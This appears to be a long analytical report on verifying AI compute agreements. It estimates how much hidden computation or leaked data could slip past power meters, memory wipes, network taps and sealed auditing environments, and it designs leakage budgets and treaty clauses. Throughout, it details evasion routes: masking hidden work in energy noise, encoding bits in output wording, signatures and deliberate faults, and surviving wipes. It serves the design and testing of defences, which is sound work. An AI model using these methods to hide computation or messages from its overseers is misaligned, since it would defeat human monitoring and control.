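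An energy meter gives only a rough indication of how much computation was done, because the energy per operation varies. On an A100, an operation on 16-bit numbers took between 1.10 and 2.19 picojoules (trillionths of a joule), depending mostly on the data. Multiplying zeros, for example, switches fewer transistors than multiplying varied numbers. The verifier has to accept any reading that an honest job could produce with data that takes a lot of energy to process. A prover can therefore run its declared job on data that takes less energy and use the energy it saves for hidden work.

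If the declared work uses a fraction h of the machine's capacity, the energy available for hidden work allows at most

β = h × (r_high − r_low) / r_hidden + ΔP / (r_hidden × F).

Here r_high and r_low are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, and r_hidden is the lowest energy per hidden operation. ΔP is the uncertainty about the power the chip uses for everything else, and F is its top speed. The cheapest hidden operations used 8-bit numbers and took 0.51 picojoules. With an uncertainty of 41.2 watts and a top speed of 312 trillion operations per second, this gives

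β = h × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 41.2 / (0.51 × 312) ≈ 2.14h + 0.26.

More declared work thus provides more cover, but it leaves the hidden work only the remaining fraction of the chip's time, 1 − h. An A100 processes 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit ones, so the hidden work can reach at most 2 × (1 − h) of the chip's 16-bit capacity. The two limits meet when the declared work uses 42% of capacity, and β is then 1.16. In the worst case, therefore, the meter can't rule out 16% more hidden operations than the whole machine could perform in the declared format.

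This may overstate the problem, because a real job might not be able to achieve the lowest energy use everywhere at once. The hidden operations that used the least energy also multiplied zeros, which computes nothing useful. To measure how much a cheater could hide, Kimpson and colleagues ran pairs of jobs that used the same total energy. The honest job used data that took more energy to process. The other did the same declared work on data that took less, and used the difference for hidden 8-bit operations. In the pair that hid the most, the hidden work was equivalent to 0.41 of a machine.

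#### From 1.16 to 0.059

The verifier can reduce β if it knows more about the work or is willing to assume more. Each row in this table also requires the conditions in the rows above it.

| Condition | β |
|---|---|
| The meter is accurate, and the declared work really ran in its declared number format | 1.16 |
| The verifier reruns the declared work under known operating conditions and measures its energy use | 0.34 |
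| Hidden operations cost at least as much energy as those in two tested language-model blocks | 0.071 |
| The chip stays loaded and running throughout the period | 0.059 |

A meter alone is not enough even for the first row, because the energy per declared operation could vary 25-fold if the prover could choose any number format. Exact replay would help. Cankaya warns that if rounding differences go unchecked, a prover could alter its software to make room for hidden computation.

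The second row depends on the chip's clock speed, which affects its voltage and so the energy per operation. According to Kimpson and colleagues, no method of observing the clock is ready for use, and without one β stays at about 1. An antenna near the rack might eventually pick up the clock frequency. Kimpson and colleagues also assume that the verifier's and prover's chips differ by only 0.05 picojoules per operation. Four cards of the same model differed by less than that, but a gap of 0.2 picojoules between different makes of chip would raise β from 0.34 to about 0.54.

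The large drop in the third row assumes that the cheater's computation uses at least as much energy per operation as a real language model. A block from such a model used at least 2.53 picojoules per operation, about five times as much as multiplying zeros. Most useful AI work may use this much energy, but Kimpson and colleagues do not claim that all of it does, and a cheater would have a strong reason to look for work that uses less.

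The fourth row excludes a cold, idle chip, which reduces the uncertainty in the background power from 41.2 to 31.3 watts. A trusted on-site measurement of this power could halve β again, to 0.030.

All these results come from one model of chip, and the team read its energy use from a counter on the chip instead of an external meter. They offer no bound for a whole facility, where the prover can choose how to spread declared work over many chips. Their main tests used operations that keep the arithmetic units busy. Text generation often spends more time moving data through memory, and the team expects the energy range to be more sensitive to this data movement.

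Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project that may provide harder tests, with one team building the monitoring and another trying to break it. The project aims to estimate computation to within 10% from the power draw of H100 chips.

#### Does a meter allow a looser limit?

For text answers, even the best result would not justify loosening the bandwidth limit. If a β of 0.059 applied to every chip in a 576-chip unit, the prover could hide computation equivalent to that of 34 chips. At 10,000 tokens per second each, 34 chips could generate 29 billion tokens a day, over a thousand times what a 5 kbit/s channel can carry. Bandwidth would still limit how much text gets out, so raising it would let out more.

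A power meter is more useful when the result of the hidden computation is short. Suppose a search would occupy the whole unit for a week and produce a 20-bit result. With β at 0.059, the prover would need about 17 weeks to run it secretly. With β at 0.41, which a cheater has already achieved on a single chip, it would need less than two and a half weeks. Power metering is therefore a promising addition to a bandwidth limit, but it can't yet replace any part of that limit.

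### Small tasks with small inputs

In *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*, Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose requiring workloads to be compartmentalised. A workload is compartmentalised if its traffic divides into separate tasks, each with a small input, a small output and limited computation in between. Every task starts from the same fixed model and software. Reuter and colleagues argue that inference naturally has this property and that frontier training cannot have it.

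A request of one million tokens takes up about 2 megabytes at two bytes per token. A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much text and, for a model of the same size, about three million times as much computation, because training on a token takes roughly three times as much computation as reading it.

A violator could try to split the training run into small tasks, but each would need the results of the one before. For a 72-billion-parameter model, the full training state (the weights and the records that the training software uses to adjust them) is about one terabyte in a common set-up. That is 500,000 times the size of a million-token request, so it can't pass between tasks as an ordinary input or output. The limit on computation is also needed, because otherwise a short instruction could start a month of hidden experiments that ended in a one-word answer.

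The rule concerns only the size of each task, so the verifier does not have to read the prover's data. Reuter and colleagues describe protocols for proving compliance without revealing confidential information. They argue that a data centre could not pass verification while training a frontier model, even with an algorithm designed to evade the rule.

The rule is much less effective against small modifications to a model. The 13-number update that Morris and colleagues trained would fit into any request, and a 6-megabyte add-on would fit into three 2-megabyte requests. Some honest work also needs large inputs. An hour of video at 5 Mbit/s is 2.25 gigabytes, over a thousand times the size of the text request, so the parties might need separate limits for video.

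Covert channels could carry training state from task to task without leaving a record, but sending the one-terabyte state would take 51 years at 5 kbit/s and two and a half years at 100 kbit/s. If the agreement covers only frontier training, compartmentalisation could therefore justify a limit of around 100 kbit/s per unit. However, the check covers only recorded traffic, and a hidden model could stay in the rack's memory from one task to the next unless the memory were wiped.

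### What survives a daily wipe

Suppose that the verifier wipes a rack of 72 chips once a day and that its disks are outside the perimeter. Nvidia lists 37 terabytes of fast memory for its DGX GB300, a rack of this size. Hidden work could fill all of that during the day, but the wipe would destroy everything except what had already left and what the wipe had missed. The amount that survives is at most

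S = R × t + U,

where R is the covert bandwidth, t is the time between wipes, and U is the memory left unwiped. The next table gives R × t, the part that escapes through covert channels.

| Covert bandwidth of the rack | Wipe every 6 hours | Wipe every day | Wipe every week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 625 bit/s | 1.7 MB | 6.8 MB | 47 MB |
| 5 kbit/s | 13.5 MB | 54 MB | 378 MB |
| 100 kbit/s | 270 MB | 1.1 GB | 7.6 GB |
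| 8 Mbit/s | 21.6 GB | 86 GB | 605 GB |

The top row is one rack's share when eight racks share 5 kbit/s, and the bottom row is Sarbakysh and Moskvin's full cap.

At 5 kbit/s, 54 megabytes could escape between daily wipes. The gibibyte that Amodo Design expects to leave unwiped would hold 20 times as much, which is what a covert channel of about 100 kbit/s could carry in a day. If each of the rack's 18 trays kept a gibibyte, the total would be 19 gigabytes. Reducing the unwiped memory would therefore do more to stop hidden work from continuing after a wipe than tightening the bandwidth limit below 100 kbit/s.

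If little memory is left over, daily wipes would close the largest gap in the bandwidth limit. A 576-chip unit could still train a 7-billion-parameter model on about 630 billion tokens in a day, judging by the speed of the Covenant run. But copying that model out at 5 kbit/s would take about 130 days, so the prover could use it only until the next wipe. A model the size of Covenant-72B would never be finished, because even one compressed update takes 36 days to send.

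Wipes also make an interconnect cap more effective, even if nobody checks the contents of the traffic. After each wipe, the rack reloads the approved weights, so a violator has to bring in all its changes so far, which soon amount to a whole new model. Bringing in 72 billion parameters at 8 bits each takes 20 hours at 8 Mbit/s. Wiping the rack and sending out a compressed update would take more time, leaving less than three hours a day for training. A trillion-parameter model would take 11.6 days to bring in, so it would never be complete before the next wipe.

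This calculation requires a cap on incoming as well as outgoing traffic. Otherwise, the prover could bring in the 72-billion-parameter model within ten minutes by hiding it in 1% of the incoming traffic on a 100 Gbit/s link.

If large-scale training were the only concern, a verifier with thorough daily wipes could allow each rack 100 kbit/s instead of 5. Each rack could then leak 1.1 gigabytes a day, which is less than one compressed update for a model like Covenant-72B. But that rate would also let a rack send out 510 million tokens of text a day, or copy out an approved 70-billion-parameter model in about 65 days, since the model is reloaded after every wipe and copying can resume where it stopped.

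Wipes would barely slow a search for a single good answer. It only has to save its current position and the best candidate so far, perhaps a hundred bits. It can send these out before each wipe and resume from the same point the next day.

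## The stricter limit on leaks to the verifier

The prover needs protection too, because the auditing environment puts the prover's model weights, software and customers' data on machines that the verifier controls. If the verifier had built its cluster to steal them, a limit of a few kilobits per second would barely hinder it.

| Secret | Size | Time at 1 kbit/s | Time at 1 bit/s | Time at 1 bit per day |
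|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model with a trillion 8-bit parameters | 8 trillion bits | 250 years | 250,000 years | 22 billion years |
| Algorithmic idea described in 4 kilobytes | 32,000 bits | 32 seconds | 9 hours | 88 years |
| Encryption key | 256 bits | 0.3 seconds | 4 minutes | 8 months |
| Answer to one yes-or-no question | 1 bit | 1 millisecond | 1 second | 1 day |

Model weights are hard to leak in either direction because they are so large, but an improvement to a model's design might fit into a few pages of code. Cankaya tolerates practically no leakage to the verifier, but leaves open how much the parties could accept from technical failures. A sensible limit would therefore cap the total number of bits leaked per year or over the life of the agreement.

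Some channels that a verifier can ignore when monitoring the prover become important at this scale. Even heat, at 0.03 bits per second, could leak the 4-kilobyte idea in 12 days. But receiving the signal would be harder for the verifier than for a prover hiding its own work, because the prover owns the building and the verifier would have to get a receiver past the prover's guards. A fully shielded room could also be practical, since there may be only three racks to protect.

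Each data centre could have its own environment, so that no secrets leave the site, even in encrypted form. But every additional environment is another place where a leak could occur. Sharing a few environments between many data centres would reduce that risk, but the prover would then need a secure way to send its records to them.

### Controlling what goes in and out

The verifier's challenges arrive over a one-way optical link. The sending end has a laser but no light detector, and the receiving end has a detector but no laser. Splitters also let the prover watch the fibre for any light travelling the wrong way.

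The rule that the clusters must agree on outgoing data stops the verifier's cluster from adding a stolen secret to its output, unless the other two add the same one. The clusters should therefore come from different suppliers and also share as little code as possible, or one attack might work on all of them. Aircraft and spacecraft already use redundant computers that check each other, though mainly to catch accidental faults. For deliberate attacks, Cankaya points to TrustGuard, in which a small device repeats a processor's arithmetic and blocks any output that doesn't match. The prototype's logic took only 3,543 lines of hardware code, few enough for a mathematical proof that it is correct.

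Comparing the clusters' outputs doesn't help if the software they all run reveals a secret. Suppose the verifier supplied a screening program that failed a record whenever a certain bit of the weights was 1. Three honest clusters would run it, agree on the result and release it, revealing the bit. Both sides must therefore approve the software before any cluster runs it. In Cankaya's design, a small trusted computer checks for both signatures.

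An AI inspector is harder to approve in this way, because nobody can fully predict its judgements. One proposal that Cankaya cites, *Agentic Witnessing*, limits such an inspector to four answers: true, false, unsure or error. Each answer can carry two bits, so a verifier that can choose its questions would need to ask 16,000 to extract the 4-kilobyte idea. The agreement should therefore limit the number of questions as well as the length of the answers.

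Even in a dispute, the verdict could list only the hashes of the suspicious data. The verdict leaves through a re-timing stage that the prover controls, as the hashes from the taps do, and a splitter lets the verifier's cluster check that the prover has changed nothing.

### Hidden bits in a signature

The verifier needs to know that a verdict is genuine. The usual solution is a digital signature, a number that only the holder of a secret key can calculate but anyone can check. If the verifier's machine signs its messages, the prover cannot reproduce the signatures, and each one can contain hidden information.

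Gustavus Simmons of Sandia National Laboratories discovered this problem in arms control. *The history of subliminal channels* (Simmons, 1998) describes a system the United States was considering in 1978 that would let the Soviet Union count the Minuteman missiles in a field of 1,000 silos without learning which silos were full. The system's reports needed signatures that the Soviet Union could check and the United States could not forge.

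Each sensor was allowed to report only whether its silo held a missile. *The Newton Channel*, by Anderson, Vaudenay and colleagues, notes that if a sensor could also reveal its location, the Soviet Union could have used the information to plan a first strike. Ten bits are enough to identify one of 1,000 silos. A map of all the full silos would take at most 1,000 bits, one for each silo. If 100 were full, as in ScienceBlogs' *revisited the mystery of the faulty disarmament protocol* (2018), it would take only about 464 bits. That article also reports doubts about Simmons's account of the treaty background and says that the United States dropped the system because of its cost.

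*The Subliminal Channel and Digital Signatures* (Simmons, 1985) explains the simplest version of the trick. Suppose every message has two valid encrypted forms that decrypt to the same text. The host country decrypts the message, finds what it expected and lets it through. The receiver also checks which form arrived, and so learns one extra bit. Simmons called this a subliminal channel because the host can see every message and still cannot detect the channel.

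In this version, the hidden bit makes forgery easier. If a genuine message must end in 16 zeros, a random forgery succeeds once in 65,536 attempts. With two valid forms for each message, it succeeds once in 32,768.

Digital signatures can hide far more without this cost. In the ElGamal scheme, for example, the signer chooses a random number r, calculates x from it, and then finds the y that satisfies

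m = u × x + r × y (mod p − 1).

Here m is the message, u is the secret key, p is a public prime number, and x and y form the signature. A dishonest signer uses its hidden message as r. A receiver who also knows u can recover it:

r = (m − u × x) / y (mod p − 1).

The signature is still valid, and anyone without the key sees only numbers that look random. According to Simmons, by 1998 the most popular signature schemes could hide a couple of hundred bits in each signature. Even a signer that doesn't share its key can hide a few bits. Anderson and colleagues calculate that a signer can force ten chosen bits into the signature by trying about 1,000 values of r, which would be enough to identify a silo.

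The work was classified, so Simmons presented the problem to other researchers as a story about two prisoners planning an escape while a warden watches them. In *On The Limits of Steganography*, Anderson and Petitcolas (1998) call the story a ruse to get academics to pay attention.

The same trick threatens AI verification. Cankaya's network taps send the verifier signed hashes, and the prover can recompute the hashes but not the signatures. If each signature hid 200 bits, 160 signatures could carry the 4-kilobyte idea. The parties should choose a scheme that allows only one valid signature for each message. The prover can then check the signature but not forge it, and the signer can't hide information by choosing among valid signatures.

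### Why faults need a budget

Even a perfectly controlled output leaks information if the verifier's machine can stop it from appearing. If the machine deliberately gives a wrong result, the clusters disagree and no verdict is released. The verifier notices the missing verdict, which can carry one bit. Cankaya therefore wants the two sides to agree in advance on how many such faults to tolerate before suspecting cheating.

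One bit per fault is too low an estimate if the verifier can also see which verdict is missing. With N verdicts a year and at most k faults, the number of possible patterns is

C(N, 0) + C(N, 1) + … + C(N, k),

where C(N, i) is the number of ways to choose i verdicts out of N. The logarithm of this sum (to base 2) is the number of bits that the faults can carry. The table assumes 11,000 audited records a day, or about 4 million a year.

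| Faults allowed per year | One verdict per record | One verdict per day | One verdict per week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 22 bits | 8.5 bits | 5.7 bits |
| 3 | 63 bits | 23 bits | 15 bits |
| 10 | 198 bits | 63 bits | 34 bits |

Combining a day's results into one verdict cuts the leak from ten faults by about two-thirds. At 63 bits a year, the 4-kilobyte idea would take about 500 years to leak, but an encryption key would take only about four years. Keys that give access to anything else should therefore never enter the environment. No workable budget can protect a yes-or-no secret, because it takes only one bit to reveal.

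Accidental failures might use up such a budget quickly. If the three racks held 72 AI chips each, and these failed as often as the chips in Meta's Llama 3 training, there would be about 37 failures a year. Allowing 37 failed verdicts a year, at one verdict a day, would let almost 170 bits through. The environment should therefore repeat failed checks internally and release its verdict at a fixed time, so that the verifier never sees a failure that a retry can fix. A machine rigged to keep failing would still use up the budget.

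Releasing whatever two of the three clusters agree on would stop the verifier's cluster from blocking a verdict. But the verifier would then depend on the third party, since the other two clusters could outvote its own.

The parties also need to decide what happens after a fault. If a disagreement automatically entitled the verifier to see more data, the verifier could cause a disagreement whenever it wanted that data. When the verifier's own cluster is the one that disagrees with the others, the investigation should begin with that cluster, inside the sealed room. The verifier must not take the faulty machine back for repair, because the machine's memory may contain the prover's secrets.

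### How warhead inspectors handled the problem

Nuclear inspectors face a similar problem when they check whether an object is a real warhead. Its radiation can confirm what it is, but a detailed measurement would also reveal design secrets. Researchers therefore built information barriers, which take the full measurement and show the inspector only a simple result.

Sastre (1988) introduced Brookhaven National Laboratory's version, CIVET, in *CIVET a Controlled Intrusiveness Verification Technology*. The prototype had a single custom circuit board with limited functions, according to Vanier, Zuhoski and colleagues in *Study of the CIVET Design of a Trusted Processor for Non-intrusive Measurements*. The two sides would develop its software together, and the system showed inspectors only "go" or "no go". *Building a dedicated information barrier system for warhead and sensitive item verification*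 reports that CIVET checked warheads and their components in exercises for the US Departments of Energy and Defense.

Sandia's Trusted Radiation Identification System (TRIS) compares an object's gamma-ray spectrum with a stored template. One side of the device handles the secret spectrum, and the other lets only approved, non-sensitive messages reach the display. The inspector may learn whether the object matches the template, but never sees either spectrum. The first version dates from 2001, and Sandia was still working on a third in 2024 (Hamel, Hammon and colleagues, 2024, *Third Generation Trusted Radiation Identification System (3G-TRIS)*).

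Another barrier, which US scientists demonstrated to a Russian delegation, shut itself down if anyone tried to breach it (*The Fissile Material Transparency Technology Demonstration*). Such a shutdown protects the measurement, but it is also a visible fault, so someone could trigger it deliberately to send a bit.

These systems are good precedents for minimal verdicts, but not for the rest of an AI auditing environment. Padilla's *Disarmament Verification Via Intrinsically Safeguarded Information* considers the main difficulty to be building an electronic barrier that can be authenticated and won't leak the host's secrets. A warhead barrier does one fixed calculation on one object at a time. An AI environment would have to run large language models, accept new screening software and check thousands of records a day, so it would have far more places to hide a fault or a message.

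### Keeping the verifier's machines away from the data

The prover's secrets would be safer if the verifier's machines never handled them. One option is to replay records only on the prover's hardware and show the verifier hashes of the inputs and outputs. This closes the leak through the verifier's cluster, but the verifier then can't see which program ran or read the text, so it can't look for forbidden uses. It can still check the size of each task, so this option works well with the compartmentalisation rule that Reuter and colleagues propose.

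Zero-knowledge proofs close the same leak, and they can also show that a particular committed model produced the output. But many of these systems make the model's architecture public, and that may be the kind of short secret that the strict limit is meant to protect. Cankaya cites one system that hides everything about the architecture except its approximate scale, but it works only for convolutional networks, a type used mainly for images. If a proof tolerates rounding differences, the prover can still use the wording of answers as a covert channel. The parties would also have to prove the result of any content screening, because the verifier can't read the text.

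A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a protected area of a processor that shields data from the machine's other software. It uses a key built into the chip to sign a report of which program it loaded. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) describes how a verifier could use such reports to check, without seeing users' data, that approved software is running. Apple, Google and WhatsApp already use similar designs for private AI services, so companies have commercial reasons to improve them.

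In an audit, the agreed software could run in a TEE on a machine that the prover owns. The verifier would then need no cluster of its own, which would remove its most direct way to steal data. But the prover would have physical access to the chip, and Gloria Z thinks a state could extract its keys relatively easily. With the keys, the prover could forge a clean report. The chip's manufacturer could also certify false keys or build in a secret way to read the data, so at least one side would have to trust a company that its rival might control.

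The report may also omit something important. An audit of WhatsApp's system found vulnerabilities arising from settings outside the signed measurement. If the parties used TEEs to monitor a whole data centre, the prover could run a second, undeclared virtual machine beside the approved one. Gloria Z calculates that 1% of a 10,000-chip data centre could perform 10²⁴ operations in about 100 days, enough to reach the strict training threshold in MIRI's proposed treaty.

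### Traffic that never varies

TEEs also do little to stop a program inside the protected area from signalling to the outside, for example by slowing down hardware it shares with other software. *IOValve* (Lee, Drean and colleagues, 2025) aims to remove such leaks altogether. Its system protects a customer who uses rented computers to run possibly malicious software on confidential data.

IOValve gives the customer the whole machine and controls its only network connection with a separate small computer on a plug-in card. The card collects data from the machine at regular intervals and sends encrypted packets of equal size on a fixed schedule. When there is nothing to send, it sends dummy data. The network card never reads the machine's memory directly, so malicious software can't delay a packet by keeping that memory busy.

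In a test without this protection, overloading the memory increased the average delay of a message from 6.06 to 8.75 microseconds, a difference that anyone on the network could read as a signal. With the card's own memory, the average rose only from 7.04 to 7.09 microseconds. Lee and colleagues also compared the full distributions of delays, using a statistic that is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that don't overlap. The protection reduced this statistic from 1 to 0.069. When they overloaded the connection to the card instead of the memory, the statistic was 0.09.

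These values are small but not zero. With 1,000 independent measurements in each group, chance alone would produce a value above about 0.061 less than 5% of the time. The test left out the fixed sending schedule, which should hide most of the remaining difference, so "leakage-free" describes the design's aim better than the test's result.

Constant traffic only slightly slowed the heavy workloads that Lee and colleagues tested on two machines. Fine-tuning Llama 3 models took 2.1% to 4.1% longer, and maximum throughput for batches of text requests fell by 1.4%. The system is less suited to chatbots, because the length of their answers is hard to predict and every packet would need room for a long one. A short verdict sent at a fixed time each day avoids this problem.

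IOValve can't replace the auditing environment, because it assumes that the customer trusts the hardware and the building's physical security. It also encrypts everything for a recipient who is allowed to read it, whereas the recipient in an audit might be stealing the data. The parties could still send data in fixed sizes on a fixed schedule, as IOValve does, using the prover's re-timing equipment and a splitter instead of a card that both sides would have to trust. The verifier would then receive a message of the same length at the same time every day, whether the audit had passed, failed or broken down, and only the agreed verdict inside it could vary.

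## Writing the limit and testing it

Leaks to the prover and leaks to the verifier need very different limits, but the parties must settle the same details before inspectors can check either one. A limit of "5 kbit/s" could mean an average over a second or a year, for one rack or a whole country, in either direction. It also doesn't specify how much data may leak in total, how sure the verifier must be, or what happens if a measurement is too high.

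### How nuclear inspectors state a goal

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states don't divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, has written goals of this kind for decades. Its *Safeguards Glossary* (IAEA, 2022) defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of material from which a state might be able to make a nuclear explosive. This is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. The figures allow for manufacturing losses.

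The IAEA also estimates conversion time, which is how long a state would need to turn the material into metal parts for a bomb. Plutonium metal takes 7 to 10 days, plutonium in used reactor fuel one to three months, and low-enriched uranium three to twelve months. These estimates assume the state has already built the factories, tested the processes and made the other parts of the bomb.

The inspection goal for a facility has a quantity component and a timeliness component. For the quantity component, inspectors must be able to conclude that no significant quantity has gone missing between one stocktaking and the next, even a little at a time. For the timeliness component, they check more often for the sudden removal of a significant quantity. The IAEA can also set a target for the probability of detecting such a loss within a given period.

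An AI agreement could define a significant quantity of information in the same way, as the smallest file that would make a violation worthwhile. The conversion time would be much shorter, because a stolen model is ready to use once it is loaded onto other chips. The verifier would therefore have little more time to detect the violation than the transfer itself takes. A low bandwidth limit makes the transfer take longer.

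### A worked budget

Suppose that the parties want to prevent a 70-billion-parameter model from leaving a building with 200,000 chips within a year. The prover could compress the weights to 4 bits each, so the significant quantity is 280 billion bits, or 35 gigabytes. Over a year, this comes to

280 billion ÷ 31.5 million seconds ≈ 8,900 bits per second.

It would be sensible to hold back half of this for unlisted channels and errors in the estimates. The known channels can then share about 4,400 bits per second, or 140 billion bits a year. The table shows one way to divide this, alongside estimates for a building at full load.

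| Route out of the building | Share | Current estimate | Achievable today? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical channels | 2,000 bit/s | no measured total | perhaps, but nobody has shown it |
| Packet timing | 1,000 bit/s | 13,000 to 670,000 bit/s | only with a stricter traffic schedule |
| Failures | 100 bit/s | 0.05 bit/s | yes, if honest failures are rare |
| Wording of model outputs | 1,300 bit/s | 40 million bit/s | no |

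The physical share has to cover everything that crosses the building's outer edge. If 20 mains cables enter the building and each leaks 20 bits per second after filtering and jamming, they use 400 bits per second of the share. Radio might get 1,000, which limits a single sender using a 1 GHz band to a signal-to-noise ratio of at most −62 dB. If each of 347 units contains a sender, the limit for each is 25 dB lower, at −87 dB, unless distance and the building's outer walls weaken the signals first. That leaves 600 of the share's 2,000 bits per second for sound, cooling water, optical fibre and magnetic fields.

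The lower estimate for packet timing assumes that the prover can vary only the number of packets on seven links. The higher estimate assumes that it can also choose when each connection closes. Keeping connections open permanently and filling the gaps with dummy packets should remove most of the leakage in both estimates. This would use more of the network's capacity, and nobody has measured how much would still leak.

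Failures use hardly any of the budget, at roughly 4,000 bits a day. Cankaya and colleagues count 13 bits for each faked failure, which is too few because the prover can also choose which answer to cut off. With 96 failures among 17 billion answers a day, that choice adds about 29 bits per failure. The larger share leaves room for software errors, which may be much more common than hardware failures.

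If the replay tolerates rounding differences, the wording of model outputs can covertly carry 40 Mbit/s, about 31,000 times its share of the limit. At that rate, the whole significant quantity could leave in under two hours. With exact replay, the prover's choice of batch size still allows up to about 5 Mbit/s, so meeting the limit would probably also require batch-invariant software. Exact replay and batch-invariant software both exist for inference, but nobody has tested them together in a monitored data centre.

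A larger significant quantity would not solve this problem. For a trillion-parameter model, the budget would be 14 times as large, but the wording of outputs alone would still exceed the amount available for all known routes by a factor of about 600.

This budget assumes a rule against free-form data such as precise temperatures. Cankaya and colleagues expect the rule to be easy to check, because the gateway hashes these fields along with everything else.

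### From a budget to a clause

The next table turns the example into terms that the parties could write into an agreement.

| Term | Example |
|---|---|
| Direction | egress, with a separate clause for ingress |
| Perimeter | the fence around the building |
| Cumulative cap | 140 billion bits in any 365 days, by all known routes together |
| Short-term cap | 500 million bits in any 24 hours |
| Quantity to detect | 280 billion bits |
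| Confidence | at least a 95% chance of detection |
| Detection time | one week after the last of it has left |
| Records | kept for a fixed number of years |

The clause needs both caps, because the prover could send its entire annual allowance in an hour if there were no daily cap, and could send 182 billion bits in a year if there were no annual cap. Both periods should be rolling, because fixed calendar years would let the prover use one year's allowance in December and the next year's in January.

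Perimeters inside the building need their own limits if the agreement also covers training spread over several units. Cankaya expects the prover and the verifier to negotiate the size of these units.

A limit for each building may not be enough for a country with many data centres. Twenty buildings that each leaked 4,400 bits per second could send out the 280 billion bits in 37 days if each sent a different part. To rule this out, the parties would have to divide the budget among the buildings, leaving each with 220 bits per second. The IAEA made a similar change in the 1990s. After discovering undeclared nuclear material and activities in some states, it began to shift some of its attention from declared facilities to each state as a whole.

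Detecting the loss of a significant quantity takes fewer checks than confirming that every route stays within its share. At 17 hidden bits per token, the prover would need about 8 million bad answers to send 280 billion bits. The verifier could detect this with 95% probability by checking about 6,300 answers a day, provided that every check is reliable. Confirming that outputs leak less than 1,300 bits per second over a year would take about 43,000 checks a day. Neither audit could enforce the daily cap, which depends on the filters, the jammers and the gateway.

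#### When a measurement is too high

A broken filter increases the amount that could leak, even if nobody exploits the fault. The parties could repair the filter and subtract the possible leak from the allowance. If a mains cable could carry 66,600 bits per second without its jammer, the prover could use up the daily cap in about two hours, so the clause should give the prover less than two hours to fix the fault or shut down the machines that the cable supplies.

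A failed replay is different, because it suggests that information may already have left. When IAEA nuclear inspectors find a broken seal or a gap in camera footage, they check the material itself before concluding that any is missing. If the state's explanations and routine inspections don't provide enough information, the IAEA can carry out a special inspection. An AI agreement could set out similar steps, with a deadline for each, and name in advance who makes the final decision.

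How long the prover must keep records matters because the verifier can recheck old records with better software. Cankaya considers this an advantage, since a violator must guess what future software will detect. The advantage disappears if the prover may delete its records after a month.

### What existing standards require

NIST lets each organisation set its own maximum bandwidth for covert channels. CSF Tools' *SC-31* lists this as one of three enhancements to NIST's SC-31 control. The other two are testing some of the identified channels to see which ones an attacker could exploit, and measuring the bandwidth of some of them while the system is in use. None of the three is in NIST's baselines, the standard sets of controls for systems of different importance, so an organisation has to choose to add them.

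The Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security products, also do not set a specific limit. They include an optional requirement to limit the capacity of illicit information flows, but whoever specifies the product chooses the maximum.

These standards were written for organisations protecting their own systems, and a verifier would need much more. The SC-31 enhancements include no combined limit for all channels, no cumulative cap and no confidence level. They also apply only to channels the organisation has already identified. Rivals could use them as a checklist of analysis, testing and measurement, but would have to agree among themselves on the numbers and test methods.

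### What a calculation leaves out

Calculated capacities are a safer basis for a limit than rates achieved in experiments, because the prover might build better equipment than the researchers had. For an unjammed power cable, MIRI's calculation gives a capacity 10 to 67 times the rate that *PowerHammer* reached with a computer's ordinary components. But if the verifier underestimates the signal, the calculated capacity will be too low.

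A calculation also covers only the channels on the list. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) describes a comparable gap in early nuclear inspections. The IAEA's early system focused on facilities that states had declared, and repeatedly failed to detect undeclared ones. Iraq came close to building nuclear weapons despite inspections, which persuaded governments to strengthen the system. The strongest later systems have had no known major failures, but they have faced only a few known attempts at serious violations.

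One way to test the list would be to have two teams compile their own lists without talking to each other. Ecologists use the same idea to estimate how many animals they have missed. If one team finds 20 channels, the other finds 18, and 15 appear on both lists, the estimated total is

20 × 18 ÷ 15 = 24.

The teams have found 23 different channels between them, which suggests that they missed about one. They have probably missed more, because both teams will have read the same research and tend to miss the same things. A third team could therefore build channels based on unpublished ideas, hide them in a test unit and see how many the inspectors find.

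#### Channels that help each other

Adding up the capacities of separate channels can also give too low a total. Suppose that two power cables each have a signal-to-noise ratio of −23 dB in a 10 kHz band. Each can then carry about 72 bits per second, or 144 together. But if the same jammer feeds identical noise into both cables, the prover can send a signal through one and use the other to measure the noise. If its receiver can subtract the noise as well as engineers have managed in radios, by 39 dB, the signal-to-noise ratio rises to 16 dB. The capacity is then

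10,000 × log₂(1 + 40) ≈ 54,000 bits per second.

This is more than 350 times the sum of the separate capacities. Each cable therefore needs its own independent noise. To check this, a test team should attack all 64 cables of a unit at once, with a receiver on each, and compare the combined rate with the rates it achieves on single cables. It should also try combinations of different channels, such as using radio to synchronise a signal in the power supply.

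### What a test team can show

A successful attack shows that at least a certain amount of information can get out, but a failed one shows only that the testers did not succeed with the methods they tried. The memory-clock channel that Zhan and colleagues built was at least 75 times as fast as any other they compared, so testers who had tried only the others would have greatly underestimated how much could get out.

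Repeating an attack helps measure how reliably the defences detect it. If they detect all 30 independent attempts, the verifier can be 95% confident that this attack would escape detection less than about 10% of the time. The result is only weak evidence of how reliably the defences would detect other attacks.

Since the prover can rehearse its attacks, a fair test would give the team attacking the system full plans, a working replica and months to prepare. The IAEA is similarly cautious in setting its conversion times, assuming that a state has already tested everything it needs. To find out how much practice matters, the parties could give one team a replica for six months and have another attack the same system without preparation. If the first team got ten times as much data out, the parties would know not to rely on quick tests.

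Cankaya expects rehearsal to help an attacker less against several layers of defence, because the attacker has to get past all of them at once, every time. He also argues that a violator would need an exploit that open testing had missed. This is a good reason to publish the design and let outsiders attack it, though a state that found a flaw this way could keep it secret.

The test should also measure more than bits per second. Cankaya asks whether a team could run undeclared work on the monitored machines at a significant scale and get the results out. By that measure, the team would succeed even if it smuggled out only a single useful 20-bit answer.

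### What monitoring can show

myctrl.tools' *SC-31(3) Measure Bandwidth In Operational Environments* warns that covert bandwidth measured in a laboratory can differ significantly from that in a working data centre. Thousands of working servers produce noise that could hide a signal or drown it out, and their power use changes constantly. The verifier should therefore repeat its measurements at different loads and after every major change to the equipment.

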